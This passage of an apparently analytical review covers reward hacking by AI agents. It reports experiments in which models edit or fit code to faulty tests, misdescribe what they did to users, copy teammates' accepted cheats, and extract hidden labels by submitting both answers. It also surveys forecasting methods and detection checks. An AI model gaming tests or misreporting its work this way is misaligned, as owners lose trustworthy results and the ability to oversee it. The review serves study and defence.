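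The strongest evidence for the objection comes from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026). Ozer and Nti gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated. The other five changed their code to fit the wrong test, or edited the test, in 65% to 100% of attempts.

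Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction that the specification takes priority, and that the agent should leave the faulty test failing and report it. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. The instruction both told the agents what to prioritize and allowed them to leave the test failing, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

But unclear priorities don't explain why agents hid what they had done, because someone unsure which instruction came first would normally mention the problem. In 97% of the 467 cheating attempts, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 34% it called its own approach a hack or cheating. Only 30% of the reports to the user explained the conflict clearly. When a faulty test expected 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code to pass it and told the user that this preserved a "calibration expectation". Kimi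 K3, by contrast, at least partly disclosed the conflict every time it cheated.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to break the rules at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. When AISI asked models about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules.

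The objection is therefore right about many results, but not all of them. Explicit instructions sharply reduce cheating in some models and barely affect others. They worked best when they named the exact conflict, which an owner can do only after foreseeing it.

There is also no single rate at which agents cheat. AISI's 14.1%, BaitBench's 57.1% and CheatBench's 78% come from different tasks and definitions of cheating, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate.

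### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run many agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how this affects cheating. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. They were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task honestly.

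When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which a program had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted cheats in the file, which rules out differences between the problems as the explanation. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate of the model used in most of the experiments from 44% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

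Agents seem to have treated the accepted label as permission. They often cited it in their reasoning, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when they saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents could also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

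Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, doing so in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar effect within single agents that played ten word games in a row. Once an agent that remembered earlier games had exploited a hidden solution, it almost always did so again.

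Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the network result depends heavily on the task.

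This suggests that when a company runs many optimising agents, one exploit accepted into a shared record could spread to the other agents. YouTube's two agents share such a record, and other systems build on the changes they have kept. If one agent raised its score by making the evaluation easier, other agents might treat its entry as a proven method. This is an inference from programming tasks, as Vaid did not test ranking systems. The effect could be weaker in ranking systems, because an agent can usually find some legitimate way to improve its score.

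### From coding tasks to hiring and ranking

In most of these experiments, the agent can steal an answer or rig a test, and a rule or the situation makes doing so wrong. Ranking agents usually face a less obvious problem, since the exploits companies have reported were changes to a model or its training that happened to suit a flawed score. These exploits look more like unrecognised flaws than broken rules. Good results that come from chance are probably common too, because these systems run so many trials.

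BaitBench is the closest match to ranking, but its data are synthetic and its largest tables have 100,000 rows, far fewer than a large platform's logs. The overall rate of reward hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, though it did not fall in the task with repeat customers. The trend may not continue at the scale of a production system.

For hiring, CheatBench is most relevant to applicants who let an agent complete a work test. Its writing task is for an interviewer, and its software task is described to the agent as a test for a job. Cheating rates on the two tasks ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the model. When an agent rewrites a résumé, there is no hidden answer to open, so the equivalent of cheating would be to invent a qualification. Pappalardo's count of unsupported sentences in rewritten résumés is the nearest measurement, but it doesn't show whether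 the models recognised that they were making things up.

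## Can the divergence be predicted before it happens?

If owners could forecast a divergence, they could pick a better metric or stop the loop early, without relying on the agent to recognise a flaw. Researchers have fitted curves to earlier runs, derived stopping rules from theory, and compared the short-term results of past experiments with what happened later. Their forecasts work fairly well for changes that resemble earlier ones, but poorly for other changes.

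### Curves that rise and then fall

The best-known curves come from experiments on chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised chatbot answers against the smaller models, and then scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

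They measured optimisation pressure by KL divergence, the measure of how far a system has drifted from its original version:

KL = Σ p_new × log(p_new / p_old)

The sum is over all possible outputs, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old systems give each one. If the old system gave a particular answer 1% of the time and the new one always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

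The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed these curves:

- For best-of-n, gain = d(a − b d).
- For reinforcement learning, gain = d(a − b log d).

Here *a* governs the early improvement and *b* the loss that eventually overtakes it. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 147 answers:

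| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Independent noise of the kind in the bookkeeping example can't produce such a fall, so Gao and colleagues mostly blame the extremal mechanism.

The best-of-n curve predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, though its form was chosen after seeing results for only up to 1,000. The values of *a* and *b* also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so experiments with small reward models helped to predict the results for larger ones.

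Later tests support the rise and fall but don't establish an exact formula for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well.

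Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can usefully optimize a proxy trained on a given amount of data. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, although log M did about as well for the smallest proxies. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing the data 500-fold across that range raises it by only about 40%.

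A developer can use this result to decide how fast to raise the limit on pressure as data accumulate. The result isn't enough to set the limit itself, which also depends on how far comparisons made for one request apply to others.

### The missing measurement

Fitting *b* requires measuring the true reward at several levels of pressure, which owners can rarely do. Gao and colleagues could because another program supplied their "true" reward. Aouad and colleagues also used gold scores to find each peak.

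*b* is hard to estimate under mild pressure. In the example above, choosing the better of two answers gives a gain of 0.39, compared with 0.44 if there were no loss term. To estimate *b*, an employer would have to hire some bookkeepers after light selection and others after heavy selection, then compare their work a year later.

The effect of an error in *b* depends on the method. If the true value is 0.25 but a team estimates 0.2, then with best-of-n the team will choose from about 1,400 answers instead of the ideal 147. It will lose only 6% of the possible gain, because the curve is flat near its peak. With reinforcement learning and the same made-up values, the true peak is at d = 20, but the team will aim for d = 55, where the gain has fallen to zero.

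The gold model also does not account for any gap between its scores and what people want. The curves describe systems that did not deliberately manipulate the score. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of doing so, as some current agents clearly are.

### Stopping before the fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires only an upper limit on how wrong the proxy could be. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much they disagree.

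Suppose a walker in a fenced field should go north-east but has been told to get as far east as possible. At first, every metre walked east also makes about 0.7 metres of progress north-east. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 60° south of east. Each metre walked along it raises the score by half a metre of eastward progress but lowers the true reward by about a quarter of a metre of north-eastward progress.

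The rule is to stop when progress on the proxy per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its rate in open ground, where θ is the largest angle the owner thinks possible. For θ = 45°, the threshold is 0.71. Progress along the fence is only 0.5, so the walker should stop there.

The rule is cautious enough to stop the walker even when continuing would help. If the fence ran 60° north of east, each metre along it would again bring only 0.5 metres of eastward progress, so the walker would stop, even though that metre would bring 0.97 metres of progress to the north-east. The walker can't tell the two cases apart without knowing the true direction.

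Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of small simulated worlds and rewards. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The true reward never fell when the rule was used, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. That loss may be acceptable where a fall would be disastrous, but a shop tuning its recommendations might prefer to take the risk.

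The researchers could calculate the angle between the two rewards because they had built both. A company would have to estimate it, for instance by having experts judge a sample of outcomes, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The theory also assumes that the score depends only on how the system behaves. RecEvolve's smaller batches could raise a model's score without changing the model, and the angle doesn't account for that.

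### Sudden changes with capability

A proxy that is harmless for one agent can fail abruptly for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. They then varied the agents' abilities, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. As agents became more capable, the true reward fell for five of the proxies, and in four of those cases the agents' behaviour changed suddenly as it fell.

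In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to brake. Suppose 19 cars travel at 25 metres per second while one merges at 15, for an average of 24.5. If the joining car stops and the others speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

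A curve fitted to the smaller networks would have shown speed and journey times improving together. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends can't predict every divergence. Tracking the proxy may not reveal one either. When they gave the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, average speed hardly changed but the true reward fell.

These agents were tiny by current standards, and greater ability did no harm with four of the nine proxies. But when a company replaces the language model in its optimisation loop, the system's ability may jump by more than Pan and colleagues tested, so seeing no proxy gaming with the old model is limited reassurance about the new one.

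### Forecasting a known loophole

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) forecasts particular exploits by a small model that learned mathematics from the verdicts of another language model, the judge. Such judges sometimes accept answers consisting only of an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the untrained model produced each empty answer by how often the judge accepted it, and called the result *exposure*.

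Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% are lone brackets and the judge accepts 60% of those, brackets receive about 3.1 rewards per step. If 1% are "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 90% of those, that phrase receives about 2.3. Exposure therefore predicts that the model will exploit the bracket first, even though the judge accepts the phrase at a higher rate.

The model exploited a loophole in 12 of 36 training runs with seven judges, and the first loophole it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based on the judge's error rate alone would have identified the right loophole in only six of those 12 runs. The researchers then recorded predictions before ten more runs and were right in nine.

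The forecast covers only the first exploit. In several runs, another loophole later replaced it because the judge accepted the new one more often. Every exploit occurred on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues also had to add the empty answers to the model's earlier training because it almost never produced them by itself. Most importantly, they started with a list of 14 loopholes. An engineer could estimate how often an agent proposes a smaller batch and how often that raises the score, but only after thinking of batch size as a possible exploit.

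In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models to write code in environments with a known loophole. They forecast the onset of exploitation, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts used the loophole. Their simulator tracks the chance that each problem leads to a correct answer, an exploit or something else. It learns from earlier runs how a reward for one attempt changes those chances across all the problems.

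The simulator learned from ten runs of a small model, then predicted the onset for a model nearly seven times larger under eight untried training plans. Its typical error was 11.3%. Estimating the onset from five real runs of the same plan gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary widely. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose the order of training problems, which delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

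Deng and colleagues also found that the model's initial rate of exploiting the loophole did not determine the onset. The apparent conflict with Lyu and colleagues, whose forecasts start from how often the untrained model produces each exploit, may come from a difference in method. Lyu and colleagues kept most of the training plan fixed, while Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate, the order of problems and the number of attempts at each. An exploit's early frequency is probably a good guide to which loophole will dominate under one training plan, but it probably won't predict well what happens under another.

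A warning may also appear during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score obtained by probing the model on wrong answers that the proxy accepts. The score rises about 40 training steps before the model starts exploiting the proxy often, which gives the owner a chance to intervene. However, this method too requires wrong answers that someone has already identified.

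### Learning from past A/B tests

Large platforms can also base forecasts on their A/B tests, since they run thousands a year and follow some for months. A *surrogate index*, a method developed by the economist Susan Athey and co-authors, combines several short-term measures to predict a long-term outcome.

Suppose a video site wants to know whether a change will keep people using it for six months. In its past data, 60% of new users who visited on five days in their first week were still active six months later, compared with 20% of other new users. A test of the new version raises the share of five-day visitors from 40% to 45%. The index predicts that six-month retention will rise from 36% to 38%.

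*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for this prediction to be right. The comparison between the two versions must be fair, which random assignment ensures. The change must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. And those measures must predict the outcome equally well in the past data and in the new test. If the site raised its visits by sending misleading notifications, the last two conditions would probably fail, because those visits are weaker evidence that someone likes the site.

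Even when the agent uses no tricks, people with more free time visit more often and also stay longer, so part of the gap between 60% and 20% is not caused by the visits. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this makes the index overstate long-term benefits. In the worst case, engagement rises while retention falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

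The method can still work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with customers' actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimate of the benefit was indistinguishable from the actual benefit. Targeting customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

A company can avoid the free-time problem by treating each past experiment as one data point. It records how much each experiment changed short-term measures such as clicks and visits in the first week, and how much it changed retention months later. It then picks the short-term measures whose changes best predicted the changes in retention. Meta's search team used earlier experiments in a similar way when it decided to give more weight to what people do after a click.

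*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that a change that helps in the short run seldom hurts in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Elaborate indices often predicted a long-term goal little better than the short-term version of that goal did. For example, this week's active users can be used to predict active users in six months. Few platforms have enough long experiments to find a better predictor.

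The exceptions involved content quality, pricing, and games that pressure players to spend money. When Facebook removed some quality terms, including penalties for clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, then recovered and overtook the comparison group's within three months. When Bing deliberately worsened some users' results, those users searched harder at first but gradually came back less often, as the engineers had feared after the bug that raised revenue.

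These exceptions matter more for an agent than their rarity suggests, because an agent selects changes for their short-term gains. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes, and 50 are of the kind that help now and hurt later. The short-term effects of the other 950 follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while those of the harmful 50 have the same spread but a mean of 2. If the agent keeps only changes with an effect above 3, it will keep about nine, and about eight of those will be harmful. Short and long tests could therefore agree very well across all the changes and still disagree on most of the ones the agent keeps.

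### Sortify's corrected forecasts

*Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Sortify, an agent at the online marketplace Shopee that tunes seven numbers in the formula for ranking products in two Southeast Asian markets. Its goal is gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold. Sortify updates its forecast after every experiment.

The offline index measures how much influence predicted sales value has on the ranking. If two products' scores differ by 3 points because of sales value, 1 because of orders and 1 because of advertising, regardless of which product each factor favours, sales value has 60% (3/5) of the influence on that pair. The index averages this share over many pairs, giving more weight to products near the top.

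Sortify assumes a straight-line relationship between the change in such an index and the change in the real outcome:

online change = α × offline change + β

It keeps separate values of α and β for six pairs of measures, and corrects them as follows:

1. It deploys a new ranking formula and collects live results for about 3.5 hours.
2. It subtracts the predicted online change from the actual one to get an error, e.
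3. It adds 0.2 × e to β, and 0.2 × e × the offline change to α.
4. A language model reviews up to 20 past rounds and may move β by up to 0.1, or ten percentage points. It may also halve or double the penalties for breaking limits on other measures, such as the influence of advertising.
5. A search program tries 5,000 settings, looking for a high sales index within the corrected limits, and deploys the best.

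Sortify predicts the online change as α times the offline change plus β, and it learns mostly by adjusting β. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0, and an offline rise of 18.2% comes with an online fall of 3.6%. The prediction was a rise of 5.5%, so the error is about −9 points. β drops by 1.8 points, but α only moves from 0.300 to 0.297. Over a few rounds, Sortify can correct forecasts that are too high by a fixed amount, but it barely corrects an error that grows in proportion to the offline change.

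In the first market, Sortify ran for seven rounds in 25 hours, starting with corrections from earlier work. Cheng and colleagues report these changes relative to a control group:

| Round | Offline sales index | Sales value | Orders | Advertising revenue | Value to advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +18.2% | −3.6% | 0.0% | +0.7% | +7.9% |
| 3 | Not given | −1.5% | +1.7% | −0.8% | −1.0% |
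| 4 | Not given | +0.2% | +1.7% | −8.7% | −8.1% |
| 5 | Not given | +1.9% | +3.8% | −5.8% | −5.6% |
| 6 | Not given | +0.9% | +2.7% | −9.4% | −10.8% |
| 7 | +41.6% | +9.2% | +12.5% | +5.7% | −8.9% |

A 41.6% rise in the offline index could mean that the influence of sales value went from 30% to 42.5%. The index was not a forecast of sales, so there was no reason to expect sales to grow by the same percentage. The team nevertheless interprets the index as too optimistic and thinks calibration helped its gains carry over into real sales.

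The two published pairs of offline and online results also can't show that the relationship changed, because a single fixed line can be drawn through any two pairs. Here that line has α = 0.55 and β = −13.6 points. Sales may have risen in round 7 simply because the search found a setting with a much higher index.

Orders may not have risen at all. Round 7 took place in the early morning and covered only about 12,000 product views, and Cheng and colleagues say the result needs checking at a busier time. If one view in a hundred led to an order and the control group was the same size, each group would have had about 120 orders. The difference between them would then have a standard error of about 13%, slightly more than the reported gain in orders.

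Cheng and colleagues also point out that the language model made fewer and smaller corrections over time, from five in round 2 to two in round 7. That could mean the forecasts were improving, but the researchers don't publish the forecast errors that would show it. One of the seven numbers kept swinging between 1.96 and 8.91, and advertisers got less value from round 3 onwards. The search limited the influence and visibility of adverts but didn't directly measure what advertisers gained, so this was another loss in something the score left out.

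The second market provides better evidence that Sortify can find a good ranking formula. In the first 11 rounds, sales value rose in only 30% of cases and fell by 2.4% on average. The team narrowed the search and changed the limits, then ran 12 more rounds, only one of which raised both sales value and advertising revenue. People chose that setting, froze it and tested it on new data for seven days. Sales value per user rose by 4.15% and advertising revenue by 3.58%. This result is far more convincing than one from 3.5 hours of data, although the paper gives no confidence intervals.

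Neither market's results show that calibration caused the gains. Cheng and colleagues did not run a version of Sortify with the corrections turned off, and in the second market people had redirected the search and picked the winner. Trying 23 settings without calibration, choosing the most promising and testing it for a week might have worked just as well.

### Stable biases and moving targets

An owner can predict the divergence if it has been stable. If an offline metric has exaggerated the benefit of similar changes by about the same factor in 50 past tests, the owner can discount the next result accordingly. In Google's measurements of ads blindness, for example, users' response to more adverts followed much the same curve each time. Forecasts of known loopholes depend on the same kind of regularity.

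A new kind of change has no record of past experiments. Amazon's team could not have learned from earlier tests how customers react to groups containing a single book, because no earlier model had produced such groups. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted also expect short-term measures to work less well for new products and radical changes. This is a problem for companies that use agents to find ideas their engineers would never have tried, because the more original an idea is, the less they can learn about it from past experiments.

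When people respond to the score, its relationship to the true result keeps changing while the owner measures it. Correcting the forecast after each round helps, but the forecast always lags behind. With Sortify's step of 0.2, if the true result falls by one point every round, the forecast settles at about five points too high. Shopee can correct its forecast six times a day, but an employer who learns once a year how its new bookkeepers have done might be working from last year's résumés when applicants have already switched to a new chatbot.

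## Can the divergence be detected while the agent is running?

An owner who can't forecast a divergence may still catch one early. The agent's own score won't reveal it, so the owner needs some other evidence, and the more trustworthy kinds tend to cost more. These are the usual checks, roughly from cheapest to dearest:

| Check | Main cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the old version again | Extra training runs | Gains that are only luck | Flaws in the score |
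| Held-out data | Data the agent can't use | Memorised answers | Shortcuts that also work on the held-out data |
| Guardrail metrics | A few more numbers per trial | Harms that someone foresaw | All other harms |
| Reading changes and logs | Reviewers' time, or an automated detector | Suspicious methods | Exploits that look like ordinary work |
| Online tests | Days or weeks of live traffic | Gains that don't reach users | Small harms in a large bundle, and gaming of the live metric |
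| Delayed outcomes | Months or years | Slow damage to the goal | Anything the owner needed to know sooner |

A company can apply the cheap checks to every change, but it has to save the expensive ones for a few.

### Running the old version again

Training the same ranking model twice gives slightly different scores, because training involves chance. Li and colleagues at Meta allowed for this in their campaign on suggested searches. In each round, their system trained about seven candidates beside a "variance probe", apparently an unchanged rerun of the current version. It accepted a candidate only if its error was at least 0.0005 below the probe's. The probes made up about an eighth of the 1,252 completed runs.

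Li and colleagues based the 0.0005 on the average difference between earlier probe runs. They don't say whether they ignored the sign of each difference, but presumably they did, since signed differences between identical runs would average out near zero. If so, and if the differences follow a bell curve, it is possible to work out how often a worthless change would pass:

1. Let *d* be the standard deviation of the difference between two runs of the same model.
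2. The average size of that difference, ignoring its sign, is *d* × √(2/π), or about 0.80*d*. This is the threshold.
3. A change with no effect passes when luck alone puts it more than 0.80*d* ahead of the probe, which happens 21% of the time.

If all 1,097 candidates had been worthless, the system would still have accepted about 233. It accepted 325, so some of the gains were very likely real. But the 29.6% acceptance rate is less impressive given that an agent could reach 21% without improving anything. The calculation doesn't show how many of the 325 passed by chance, because useful candidates pass more often than worthless ones and harmful candidates less often.

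Lucky passes also come in clusters because all the candidates in a round are compared with the same probe. About 45% of the worthless candidates in a round will pass if the probe scores one standard deviation worse than usual, but fewer than 2% will if it scores one standard deviation better.

A higher threshold rejects more of the lucky changes, but also more of the good ones:

| Required lead over the probe | Worthless changes that pass | Expected number if all 1,097 were worthless | Changes with a true gain of 0.0005 that pass |
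|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 21% | 233 | 50% |
| 0.0010 | 5.5% | 61 | 21% |
| 0.0015 | 0.8% | 9 | 5.5% |

Averaging four runs of each version would cut the 21% to 5.5% and still pass half of the true gains of 0.0005, but it would take four times as much computing.

Another check that takes little work is to compare the sum of the recorded gains with the total improvement. If all 325 gains had been real and had added up, the error would have fallen by at least 0.16, but it fell by 0.022. Some changes probably overlapped or never reached the final model, so luck may not explain the whole gap. But the ten largest contributions that Li and colleagues list add up to 0.0227, slightly more than the whole improvement, so the other changes in the final model together achieved nothing. The agent removed one harmful change 18 experiments after accepting it, though Li and colleagues say that it did not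 correct itself consistently.

Rerunning the old version doesn't expose a flaw in the score, such as the one behind RecEvolve's smaller batches. The owner could catch that kind of exploit by scoring the old model under the new settings. If the old model's score also jumps, the gain came from the scoring. A program can run this check on every candidate, without anyone guessing which setting caused the gain.

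### Why held-out data wears out

Held-out data, which the agent never trains on, immediately exposes memorised answers, as it did in the experiment with Quran verses. The agents in that experiment received failure reports that included the correct verse numbers, and Codex hard-coded those numbers. Askarbekuly and colleagues now advise that such reports may show the agent's inputs and predictions but never the correct answers.

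Hiding the answers may not be enough if the agent can see its score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, and the agents outperformed human researchers. But Akhbari (2026) reports in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* that agents in that project submitted both possible labels for a held-out example and compared the scores. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no examples, changing one answer would move an accuracy of 75.0% to either 75.1% or 74.9%, which would reveal the correct label, so an agent could learn every label with 1,000 such submissions.

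An agent can also overfit to a held-out set by reusing it, without trying to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept only the columns that seemed to predict the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set.

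About 500 of the 10,000 columns pass both tests by luck. Each predicts the held-out labels correctly only about 50.6% of the time, but combining all 500 raises this to about 63%. If the analyst had written down 10,000 random classifiers in advance and reported the best one, its held-out score would have been only about 52%. Most of the inflation in the score therefore comes from using earlier results to build each new version, which is also how an agent works when it keeps the changes that raise its score.

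Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy, a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits something to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program measures it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two results are close, the program returns the training result, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the held-out data.
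4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the held-out result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, this prevented the false 63%. In a second experiment, where 20 columns did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

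The remedy suits large platforms better than small employers. The amount of data it needs grows with the inverse square of the error the owner can tolerate. A team looking for gains of 0.001 instead of 0.04 must measure them 40 times as precisely, which takes about 1,600 times as much data. In the example above, that would be 16 million held-out examples, which is feasible for a video site but not for an employer with four hundred applicants.

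Evidence is mixed on how quickly agents overfit to real held-out sets. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) cites work that found overfitting when researchers used the same benchmark to improve the software around an agent and to report the result.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found that test scores lost little reliability with repeated use. The researchers set agents to work on 30 past data-science competitions and measured where each result would have ranked among the human entrants. When agents chose their own test data and reported their own scores, they beat 56.8% of entrants after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. The researchers then fixed the test data in advance, hid the labels, had a separate program do the scoring, and kept another set of data for choosing the final entry. With these changes, agents beat 71.8% of entrants after 24 hours and 76.0% after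 72.

To test whether the agents were overfitting to the search data, the researchers compared choosing the final entry by its score on that data with choosing it by its score on the untouched set. The results were nearly the same, so the researchers conclude that inconsistent evaluation, not memorisation, caused the earlier decline. In some runs, a bug in an agent's own scoring code produced a perfect score, after which the search could not progress. The researchers add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

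Meta's search agents ran for much longer. Li and colleagues scored every candidate on the same two fixed sets, of 131,072 and 55,234 examples. The final model also produced a live gain, so its offline gain did not come entirely from quirks of those sets, but the live gain doesn't show how much of it did.

### Shortcuts that still work on held-out data

Even a perfectly secret held-out set can fail to reveal a shortcut, because splitting one collection of data at random leaves the same quirks in both parts. Akhbari gives the example of agents that learned to give the most frequent answer to maths problems. They had not memorised individual problems, so the shortcut worked just as well on the held-out ones.

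Ranking logs have similar quirks. Meta's first objective for its search agents rewarded them for predicting visits that people would have made anyway. A random tenth of the log would contain the same people opening the same profiles, so a model that had learned only their habits would pass a test on that tenth.

Held-out data is more useful when it differs from the training data in the same way that data in real use will. BaitBench's hidden test exposed the customer lookup because all the customers in the test were new. A shop could similarly test on data from a later month or another country. But the log doesn't show how customers would react to a book that the shop had never shown them, so no split of the log can test that.

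### Guardrails

An average can rise while an important part of it gets worse, which *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) calls an inversion. For example, if 90% of searches are easy and a change improves their results by 0.5 points but worsens results for the hard 10% by 3 points, the average still rises by 0.15 points. A guardrail that tracks the hard searches separately catches the problem with almost no extra work, because the system has already scored them.

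Smaller groups, however, have noisier scores. A group with a tenth of the data has about three times as much noise as the whole. If an owner sets 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of harmless changes will set off at least one. Engineers who see that many false alarms may loosen the limits or stop paying attention. *Search Discipline* points out that once a model is good, the differences between candidates' averages are often within the noise, so the group scores matter most when the owner is looking for the smallest effects.

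Guardrails also share the flaws of the evaluation they come from. A smaller batch would improve almost any measure of how high the right item ranks within it, so several such guardrails could all have good scores at once.

### Reading the changes and the log

Someone who reads an agent's code may notice a trick that no metric covers, such as verse numbers typed into a program. Meta's agents completed about 35 candidates a day. At ten minutes each, a person would need nearly six hours a day to read them all, or under two to read only the accepted ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a monitor must approve an agent's code before training begins, and a separate evaluator keeps the held-out data.

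Reading an agent's work shows how it got its score but is a poor way to judge how much of the gain is real. After seeing the memorised verses, Askarbekuly and colleagues predicted that Codex's method would fail on new data, but it performed best.

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapted Karpathy's loop, keeping its written instructions, single editable script and fixed scoring program. A log records every attempt, including failures. After the search ends, the researcher scores the result once on data the agent never had access to.

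The agent's task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average is famously hard to beat at this. Claude Code ran the search three times, making 661 attempts in all, on data up to the end of 2016. Only afterwards did Shin assemble the data for 2017 to 2025. The table shows how each run's typical forecast error compared with that of the simple average:

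| Run | Attempts | Data used in the search | Later data | Later data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5% lower | 14% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower | 26% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher | 17% higher |

Run 3 looked better than run 1 on the search data but did worse than a naive baseline on the later data. The other two runs kept part of their gains, but 36 quarters are too few to rule out luck (one-sided p-values of 0.18 and 0.13). The agent's language model may also have learned something about the years after 2016 in training, which would make the final test less blind than it looks. Shin calls such results a guardrail rather than proof.

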